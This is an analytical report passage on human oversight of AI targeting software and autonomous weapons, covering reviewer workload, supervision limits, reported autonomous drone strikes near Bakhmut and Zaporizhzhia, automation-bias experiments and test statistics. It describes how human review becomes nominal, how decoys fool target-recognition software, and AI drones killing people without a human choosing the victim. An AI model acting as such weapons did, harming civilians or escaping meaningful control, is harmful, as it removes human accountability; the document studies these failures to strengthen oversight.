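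Suppose a proper check takes 15 minutes, which gives a reviewer time to trace the reports to their sensors, find a recent image, look for protected sites that are missing from the map and write down the reasons for the decision. The cell can then check about 100 nominations per shift. If the other 140 go ahead unchecked, they will include 14 of the 24 invalid nominations, assuming those are spread evenly.

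The commander has four main options, all with illustrative figures:

| Option | What it involves | Result per shift |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Eight instead of three | All 240 nominations get a proper check |
| Fewer nominations | About eight an hour instead of 20 | All 100 get a proper check |
| Sorting by risk | A two-minute look at each, then a proper check of the riskiest | 68 get a proper check, 172 only a quick look |
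| Admitting that control is nominal | Three reviewers and 240 nominations, as before | Each gets less than half of a proper check |

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest solution. Checking everything takes 3,600 minutes, and a reviewer who is busy 70% of the time can supply 504, so eight are needed. But forces often buy this software because they lack people, and they may not be able to find five more trained reviewers for each shift.

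Cutting the number of nominations requires no extra staff, but about 126 of the 140 nominations that the cell gives up would have been valid. The commander also has to choose how to cut them. One easy way is to raise the software's confidence threshold, but this tends to remove well-hidden targets, which may be the important ones.

Most commanders would probably choose to sort by risk. Like sorting by confidence score, this depends on picking out the right cases. A two-minute look at each of the 240 nominations takes 480 minutes and leaves time for 68 proper checks. If the quick look is no better than chance at finding invalid nominations, about 17 of the 172 that get no further check will be invalid. "Risk" should also cover how much harm a mistake would do. A truck in empty desert may be as likely to be misidentified as one outside a school, but a reviewer with time to check only one should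 check the one outside the school.

The cell also needs a rule for the 172 unchecked nominations. They can go ahead or wait until someone has time to check them. Sorting saves the reviewers' time in both cases, but if the unchecked nominations wait, the commander has in effect chosen fewer strikes.

A commander who rejects the first three options should at least record that reviewers had 6.3 minutes for a 15-minute job. Superiors will then know what they are accepting and have a reason to restrict the cell to places where a mistake would do less damage, although the reviews themselves will be no better.

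These figures are still optimistic because they leave out the time spent watching approved targets. If one of the three reviewers is always doing this, the other two have 1,008 minutes at 70% occupation, enough for 67 proper checks. Nominations also rarely arrive at an even pace. If a satellite pass produces 12 at once, each reviewer gets four and starts the last one after 45 minutes. If that last one is a headquarters that will move within half an hour, it will be either lost or struck without a check. Deciding in advance which of the two to accept is better than leaving the choice to a tired reviewer.

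Sudden surges can also make people less accurate. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms and asked for the colour of a drone that vanished partway through. Changing the swarm by two or four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight, people did worse than when it had stayed at the new size throughout, and when it shrank by eight they did better. This task is very different from reviewing a strike, so the study is only weak evidence that the pacing of a targeting cell's work matters as well as the total amount.

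### How many machines one person can supervise

Someone who supervises drones or robots has a similar problem, and researchers have a formula for it. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person takes to bring it back up. Then

number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

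If a reconnaissance drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can supervise five drones (8 ÷ 2 + 1). While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to four others.

The formula gives a maximum, and plans should stay below it. With five drones, the operator is busy for all of every ten minutes. Keeping the operator busy no more than 70% of the time would allow only three. The formula also holds only if each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If jamming affects all five at once, the last drone waits eight minutes. An enemy can cause this deliberately, and will probably do so when the delay would do the most harm.

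Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of two minutes, the capacity in the example falls from five drones to three. In the paper's own experiment, predicted capacity fell by 36% in the most automated version and by up to 67% in the others. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. In one version, the software pointed out upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and queues grew longer.

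Even the corrected formula uses averages, which can be falsely reassuring. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks, estimates that one person helping ten robots would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may wait for help. A robot on a workbench can pause until someone comes, but a drone over a town uses up its battery while it waits.

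Experiments do not agree on how many vehicles one person can supervise, and Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a universal number. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found that adding simulated search robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. Cummings and colleagues report that people supervising simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles did significantly worse with 16 than with eight or 12, and air traffic studies found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft.

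Other researchers put the number of robots one person can supervise much higher. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They studied two trained commanders who took turns directing a swarm of ground robots and drones at an American army training site in November 2021, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset, heard a sound when a robot detected a hazard, and could hide whole classes of objects to keep the view manageable. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as speech and physical activity, and only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates counted as overload.

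In Oregon State University's account of the study, Julie Adams compared the commanders' job to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. They did not steer the robots one by one. They also did not have to work out what the robots had found, because printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot identified each one by reading its tag and looking it up in a table. The study is good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but it had only two commanders, so it is weak evidence of how many people could do it. Because the commanders did not have to identify anything themselves, the study is not evidence that one person can check the targets of 100 weapons.

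The definition of neglect time explains most of this disagreement. A robot searching an empty building can work for a long time without attention. For a weapon in a busy street, "acceptable performance" includes not attacking the wrong person, and the scene can change in seconds. The weapon's neglect time is therefore close to zero, and the formula gives an answer of one.

### Limits set before launch

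When an attack is too fast for live supervision or the enemy jams the radio link, people can control the weapon only through limits set beforehand. Just Security argues that limits on area, target category and time can do more than a last-minute intervention. A commander can also limit the number of engagements and specify when the weapon must stop. The table applies these limits to an invented munition that searches a valley for rocket launchers.

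| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | One model of rocket launcher | The software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher |
| Area | A valley three kilometres wide | Jamming makes the munition misjudge its position |
| Duration | 20 minutes | A bus arrives after ten |
| Number of engagements | Two | Both follow from the same mistake |
| Conditions for stopping | Turn away if people are near the target | The camera cannot see people under trees |

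A limit is only as reliable as the machine's ability to detect when it applies. Time limits are the easiest to detect, since a clock works without a radio link. Conditions such as "if people are near" rely on the same kind of image recognition that a commander may have reason to doubt.

Limits on area and duration also depend on what surrounds the area. Suppose a drone has just found no civilians in the valley, and the nearest ones live five kilometres away by road. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour could arrive in six minutes. If soldiers have closed the road, people on foot would need about an hour. The munition's 20-minute limit is therefore reasonable if the road is closed but far too long if it is open. This calculation assumes that the drone missed nobody, which is hard to be sure of in a wooded valley.

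Commanders must also decide what the weapon does if it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can stop strikes by jamming the link. If it continues, nobody can correct a mistake. A force might let the weapon continue against a radar on an empty coast but require it to break off near a village, so commanders have to make this choice for each mission rather than rely on one factory setting.

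### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an attack that relied entirely on decisions made before launch. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut in 2024 in "Terminator mode", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). They had no video feed or link to an operator, and struck whatever they identified in a chosen area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. His company later sent piloted drones, which found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, Niles writes in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the test.

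The only source for the account is one manufacturer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack.

If the account is accurate, people chose the area, the time and the number of drones, and set a rule that anything the drones identified there was a target. They did not decide to attack these two soldiers or this truck. The number of drones may have limited the damage, at least if each could strike only once, and the batteries limited how long the attack could last. After launch, people had no control on several of the six dimensions set out earlier, such as the ability to affect the system.

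What they could know depended on how well they had watched the area beforehand. On a heavily contested front, they may have had good reason to expect only Russian soldiers there. But that would not have been enough, because the law of war also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. No one can tell from earlier surveillance whether a soldier will surrender ten minutes later. Choosing an area can replace choosing targets only if everything that may turn up there is a lawful target for as long as the weapon is active. That might be true of a patch of open sea, but it is rarely true on land.

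The later inspection showed what the drones had destroyed, but not what they had recognised or whether any of them had attacked something else and missed. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to examine. An onboard recorder would help only if someone recovered it.

Attacks with narrower limits can still kill civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Operators had directed it to that station, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target on the final approach, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays the New York Times. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. This attack covered a much smaller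 area and had a more specific type of target than the one near Bakhmut, but its limits only restricted what the drone should aim for, not where it would explode if it failed to get there.

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Calling the drone "fully autonomous" can distract from the human decision that mattered most, to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, worries that operators may escape liability because they "selected a target category, not a victim". But choosing the category and place is also a decision. People who know they will see nothing after launch have more reason to find out beforehand who is likely to be there.

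### Short tasks in a known space

Automatic anti-missile guns on ships have worked within limits of this kind for decades. Each engagement lasts seconds and takes place close to the ship, where very few harmless objects fly in at the speed of a missile. The crew is on board, so it can see what is nearby and switch the gun off. The drones near Bakhmut had none of these advantages. They searched an area their operators could not see, and their targets were people and vehicles, which are much easier than missiles to confuse with something harmless.

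The Patriot incidents of 2003 show how a defensive task can exceed its limits. Friendly aircraft shared airspace with the missiles that Patriot was there to stop, and nearby batteries caused false tracks. Each decision took seconds, but Cummings and colleagues write that crews typically left the system in automatic mode. The relevant duration is how long that mode stays on, because an aircraft may fly past at any time while it is active.

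Speed does not always rule out a human decision in air defence. THAAD, an American system that intercepts ballistic missiles, automates much of the search, the analysis and the choice of response, but Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo say a person still carries out the response. A force that wants software to take over that step should first work out how many seconds the operator would have. If the operator would have 15 seconds, the crew should switch on the automatic mode only after confirming that the airspace is clear of friendly aircraft, and switch it off before those aircraft return.

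## Anticipating how people will use machine advice

A reviewer with enough time, a clear screen and a working cancel button can still approve a bad strike because the software proposed it. Human review makes strikes safer only if reviewers catch the machine's errors, so a force needs some idea of how often they will catch them before it relies on review.

In the example cell, 24 of each shift's 240 nominations are invalid. Reviewers who catch 80% of them let about 5 through, and reviewers who catch 20% let about 19 through. The catch rate alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The table therefore also shows how many of the 216 valid nominations the reviewers wrongly reject. All the rates are illustrative.

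| Reviewers | Invalid nominations caught | Valid nominations rejected | Approved strikes that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 19 of 24 (80%) | 11 of 216 (5%) | 5 of 210 (2%) |
| Trusting | 5 of 24 (20%) | 2 of 216 (1%) | 19 of 233 (8%) |
| Suspicious | 19 of 24 (80%) | 86 of 216 (40%) | 5 of 135 (4%) |
| Guessing | 5 of 24 (20%) | 43 of 216 (20%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |

The guessing reviewers reject one nomination in five at random, so 10% of what they approve is invalid, the same share as with no review. They reject 48 nominations per shift and the careful reviewers reject only 30, so a commander who only counted rejections would think the guessers were more thorough.

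### Automation bias, aversion and anchoring

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Reviewers make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as a recommendation to strike a television crew's van. They make errors of omission when they assume nothing is wrong because the software has raised no alert. The software may raise no alert about a new clinic, for example, if nobody has added it to the map. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors.

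Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In a targeting cell this usually means missing valid targets, but it can get people killed if the software has flagged a building as a clinic. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count the USS Vincennes case as aversion, although a crew that misreads a display under fire has not necessarily decided to distrust it.

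Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number a person considers. If the screen opens with "92% match", a reviewer who has doubts may settle on 80%, when the pictures alone would have suggested 50%. People can also anchor on their own first answer, so anchoring can lead them to accept bad advice or to reject good advice.

### Soldiers and cadets

The study closest to a real targeting cell found aversion to machine advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than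 the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars so often claim people will rubber-stamp targets that the idea risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust software more than they trust colleagues, but much weaker evidence that they would catch the software's errors, because the comparison concerns the source of the information, not its accuracy. Suppose reviewers approved 80% of an analyst's invalid nominations and 70% of the software's. They would be averse to the software but would still approve about 17 of the cell's 24 invalid nominations.

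Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

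In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92% of errors, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the machine would have approved the error without switching.

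Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at this task is probably not the whole explanation.

I doubt the same experiment's apparent finding that aversion is far more common than bias. Cadets were counted as failing to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures appear to include people who did not switch because their first answer was already correct. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 44.4% of all trials is nearly nine in ten of the trials with correct advice. Cadets who got 77% right during practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often.

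Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian officer cadets clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The cadets controlled a remote gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

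Correct labels could have helped these cadets, who in one series of clips made the right decision much less often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Ignoring the labels kept them from being misled by wrong ones, but it also meant that correct ones did not stop them from shooting at people with cameras.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Experiments on civilians have produced much more alarming results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants flew a simulated armed drone over 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds apiece, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again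 and decided whether to fire a missile. Before starting, they saw pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike, to make them take the task seriously.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

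Random advice can push people's accuracy below 50% in the cases where they disagree with it. Someone who is right 65% of the time will also be right in about 65% of those disagreements, so if they gave in every time, they would be right in only about 35% of them.

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. Students reacted the same way whether it was in the room or on a screen, and online participants gave in to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text display in 65.1%. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that people may resist advice to attack more than advice to hold fire.

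"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this, because someone with a hazy memory and a seemingly competent partner has some reason to give in. The robot had told participants that it was programmed to process such images, and online participants rated it as more capable than themselves. Participants never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the advice was worthless. A targeting cell can end up in the same position if nobody tells its reviewers what earlier strikes actually hit.

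### When people follow and when they refuse

The results of these experiments probably differ largely because of how much people could see for themselves. The Australian cadets watched a clip of about 20 seconds and could look for the weapon, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. Within Holbrook's experiment, students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

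In the example cell, a reviewer with a recent, sharp image can resist bad advice, but one with a blurred image from 40 minutes ago will tend to follow the software. The software may be working from the same blurred image, so reviewers are likely to trust it most when its advice is least reliable.

People's knowledge of AI also affects how readily they follow its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and scored their knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.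 Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice.

The curve suggests that a half-day introduction to AI could make reviewers more inclined to follow its advice, but it does not establish this, because the study did not assign participants their level of experience. Few participants were at the expert end, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer could be right.

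More reliable software can make people worse at catching its errors. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an upgrade cuts the cell's invalid nominations from 24 to 6 per shift, but reviewers catch only 20% of them instead of 80% because they now rarely see an error. About 5 invalid nominations still get through per shift, the same as before. This is an unfavourable case, and a smaller fall in the catch rate would preserve some of the upgrade's benefit.

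Reviewers may also follow software because they are ordered to. According to early press reports, Israeli operators took seconds to approve targets from Lavender, a system that lists suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If a commander tells reviewers to approve everything above a certain score, they are not biased when they do so, and the commander has to change the order because redesigning the reviewers' screen will not help.

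### How far students stand in for crews

Studies of students and online volunteers can show that a tendency exists, such as unsure people following a partner who seems competent, but they are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would do the same. The West Point results suggest that studies of civilians may overstate the problem, because civilians know less about the task and have little experience making high-stakes decisions.

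Short experiments may also understate overreliance on machine advice. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas a reviewer in the example cell handles 80 nominations in a shift, about 72 of them valid, and after some months may have stopped expecting errors. The cadets also had no commander waiting for targets. Kahn and colleagues measured only errors of commission, so their experiment could not show whether cadets would notice something the software had failed to mention, like the missing clinic.

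Surveys of serving officers are of limited help in predicting how they will use machine advice, because they measure attitudes rather than behavior. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems for a large war on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with people. It fell to 0.47 for systems with the highest civilian death toll. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The officers clearly do not consider themselves uncritical, but an officer who distrusts AI in a classroom can still approve its 70th nomination of the night without opening the picture.

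Most of these experiments also leave out whether advice changes how responsible people feel, which matters if one purpose of human control is to have someone who can answer for a strike. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2025) studied both people's decisions and how responsible they felt. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The researchers also studied the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. A force could include the same measure in trials of its own reviewers.

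The Israeli experiment is the best available guide to soldiers' attitudes at the moment of approval, and the West Point experiment is the best available guide to whether future officers resist wrong advice. Neither provides a catch rate that a force could use for its own cell. The range from 20% to 80% is wide because nobody can narrow it without testing the cell's own reviewers on the software they use.

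### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's cannot anchor on the machine's answer. This precaution is sensible but not enough. Holbrook's participants all answered first, and most still switched to the robot's answer when it disagreed. The West Point cadets also answered first and rarely switched to a wrong answer. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much answering first helps.

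The best evidence for making people think before they accept machine advice comes from planning healthy meals, a task with much lower stakes. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced overtrust in this task with measures that encouraged analytical thinking. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation, or showing the advice only when someone asks for it.

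Both are hard to apply in the example cell because the nomination is itself advice. Anyone who receives a picture for review already knows that the software nominated the place as a target. To hide this, the cell would have to mix in places that the software did not nominate. Adding 60 such places to the 240 nominations would give reviewers 25% more work, and they already lack time for proper checks. The cell could do this for a small sample, or in training.

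### Displayed confidence and warnings

Information about an adviser's reliability can help only if it is accurate. At West Point, the researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets calibrate their trust well. But the advisers described as well tested were no more likely to be right, so the description gave cadets a reason to follow wrong advice too.

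A force should therefore check its confidence scores before displaying them. If the cell's software marks 120 nominations as "95% certain", about 6 should be invalid. If 12 are invalid, the display encourages reviewers to check these nominations less carefully even though they are no more likely to be valid than the rest.

General warnings that a machine can be wrong have had mixed results. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment described itself as fallible, and people followed it anyway. The Australian cadets also knew that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suspect that this is partly why they ignored the correct ones as well. "Both reports come from one sensor" is more useful to a reviewer than "The software may be wrong" because it identifies which nomination to doubt and suggests what to check. However, none of these experiments tested warnings that specific.

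### Explanations

In *Black Box Warfare*, participants were more averse to strikes proposed by software than to those proposed by intelligence officers, but more detailed explanations eliminated this gap. According to the abstract, as reported by Schneier on Security, the added detail also led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

Reducing reviewers' aversion to machine advice is an improvement only if they do not also start accepting bad advice. If explanations made the suspicious reviewers in the first table trusting, the cell would approve 84 more valid targets per shift and 14 more invalid ones. Researchers who measured only willingness to approve would count this as a success.

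Explanations can also backfire. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand too much mental effort can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A phrase such as "vehicle pattern consistent with headquarters" sounds like a reason but gives a reviewer nothing to check. The sensor's name, the time of the picture and a link to it would be more useful, even if they seem less impressive.

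### Planted errors and second reviewers

Trainers can plant wrong nominations in practice sessions and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. None of the experiments described here tested this. It is worth trying because Holbrook's participants had no chance to learn that their adviser was unreliable, and planted errors would give reviewers that chance. But reviewers may learn to spot only the kinds of error that trainers think of. They may also become too suspicious if a third of the practice nominations are wrong and only a tenth of the real ones are. Trainers should therefore vary the errors and count the valid nominations that reviewers reject as well as the invalid ones they catch.

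In theory, a second reviewer can catch most of the invalid nominations that the first one misses. If each reviewer catches 80% of them and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both, or about 1 of the cell's 24. If each catches only 20%, about 15 still get through, so a second reviewer is a poor remedy for careless checking.

The calculation also depends heavily on the two reviewers' mistakes being unrelated. If the 5 errors that the first reviewer misses all involve clinics missing from the map, a second reviewer with the same map will probably miss them too. Seeing the first reviewer's approval can be as misleading as seeing the software's, since the West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. The second reviewer should therefore decide without knowing the first one's decision and, if possible, use a different source of information.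 At 15 minutes per check, the cell could do this for only about 50 nominations per shift, so it would have to reserve double review for strikes near civilians.

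## Testing the reliability of the machine and the team

A force has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, test the software alone, and then test both in unfamiliar conditions. Success in one of these tests is weak evidence of success in the others. A program may recognise trucks very well without improving its users' decisions about which trucks to strike, and a team that does well in open desert may do badly in a forest.

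### Error rates depend on the place

Tests of the software alone usually produce three numbers, which the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) defines in its rules for operational tests of AI. Accuracy is the share of the software's answers that are right. Precision is the share of its nominations that are valid, which in the example cell is 216 of 240, or 90%. Recall is the share of the real targets that it finds. The cell cannot work out recall from its own nominations, because they leave out whatever the software missed. To measure recall, testers need an area where they already know which targets are present. If they hide 300 vehicles there and the software finds 216, its recall is 72%.

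Accuracy can be badly misleading when targets are rare. In a district where 10 of 1,000 vehicles are military, software that never nominates anything is 99% accurate. Precision is more informative, but it varies from place to place even with the same software. The table describes hypothetical software that nominates 90% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones.

| Military vehicles among 1,000 | Military vehicles nominated | Civilian vehicles nominated | Precision |
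|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

A supplier that ran its trials in the first district could truthfully advertise 91%, even though more than half of the nominations would be wrong in the second. An error rate therefore means little unless the test report states where, when and against what the testers measured it.

### Who tests, and when

American forces test in stages that partly overlap. Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while engineers are still building it. In operational testing, ordinary users try to do their real job with the system under realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines what a weapon does to its target and how well the weapon survives attack, and for AI the manual extends this to attempts to fool the model or corrupt its data. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set requirements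 and guidebooks explain how to meet them. Recent guidebooks from the Department of Defense include the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and one on autonomous systems (2025), completed that September.

The manual's most useful rule is that testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including some examples unlike anything in the training data. Developers may see the examples they use to train and tune a model, and they share a further test set with the testers. Without the independent set, a supplier can produce a model that passes because it has in effect memorised the test examples.

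The manual also requires testers to evaluate the people and the machine together, including whether users can predict what the system will do and can notice and react when it does something unexpected. The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, which includes the language models that commanders are now most likely to ask for advice. The Pentagon excluded both because it did not consider its test methods for them mature enough.

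JSP 936, the British defence ministry's AI rulebook, covers a system's whole life. British practice also relies heavily on the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

American rules have become more detailed while the office that oversees operational testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop redundant work and cut civilian staff. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts. It reports that some programmes left the oversight list because the Pentagon had cancelled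 or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight.

Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and GAO accepts that they streamlined some processes. But remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Fewer people outside a programme can now judge whether its tests were good, though the cuts do not mean that any particular system went untested, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves.

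### What a clean record proves

Suppose a supplier says that its software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck less than 1% of the time. Testers show it 100 ambulances and it makes no mistakes. This doesn't prove the claim, because software with a 2% error rate would have about a 13% chance of doing the same.

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard is to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains, called the 95% upper bound, solves

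(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For more than about 30 trials, the answer is very close to 3/n.

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The supplier therefore needs 299 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%. If one trial fails, it needs 473 trials in total, with no other failures. Even software with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the promised limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials and so needing the longer test. Testers should decide beforehand how they will respond to a failure, because they may be tempted to fix the fault, leave out the failed trial and carry on counting. The count has to restart from zero after a fix because the earlier trials tested a different version of the software.

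The 3/n rule covers faults that never appeared during the test. But reviewers will certainly miss some invalid nominations, so testers have to estimate how many. Suppose testers plant 24 errors, as many as the cell's reviewers would meet in one shift. If the reviewers catch 19, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 60% to 91%. Catching 160 of 200 would narrow that range to 74% to 85%.

Getting that second result takes a lot of work. Only a tenth of the cell's nominations are invalid, so a realistic test that includes 200 invalid ones needs 2,000 nominations, or 500 hours of reviewing at 15 minutes each. Testers could make half the nominations invalid and finish in 100 hours, but this would make reviewers unusually suspicious, as it would in training. With only three reviewers, the results also depend mostly on those individuals, so they become a less reliable guide to the team's performance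 if one of them leaves.

### New terrain, decoys and updates

All of these bounds assume that the trials resemble the cases the system will meet and that each trial gives the testers new information, but neither assumption is safe in war.

If the 299 ambulance pictures are frames from a film of ten ambulances, the test is closer to ten trials than to 299, and ten clean trials support a bound of only 26%. Failure rates can also vary with terrain. Software that fails 1% of the time in the open and 10% of the time under trees will fail 2.8% of the time overall if a fifth of its work is in woodland. Testers who want a 1% bound for each condition have to repeat the test in each one. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and decoys or no decoys make 24 combinations, which need 7,176 clean trials at 299 each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence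 Enabled Systems*, a page from its developmental testing office, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

Simulation can supply many of these trials cheaply, and the manual encourages it for rare and dangerous conditions. But if the programmers made a mistake about how leaves look to an infrared camera, every simulated forest will repeat it, so someone has to check the simulator against real forests first.

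Enemy deception undermines a bound on the software's failure rate more than bad weather does, because an enemy searches for the software's weak points. An enemy may need a hundred attempts to find a decoy that works, and will then use it every time. The software's average failure rate in earlier tests is a poor guide to how often that decoy will fool it. Testers can pay a team to play the enemy and report how long the team took to fool the system, what it needed to know and how much the trick cost. These results will not fit into a single percentage, but they give a commander a better idea of how the software will hold up.

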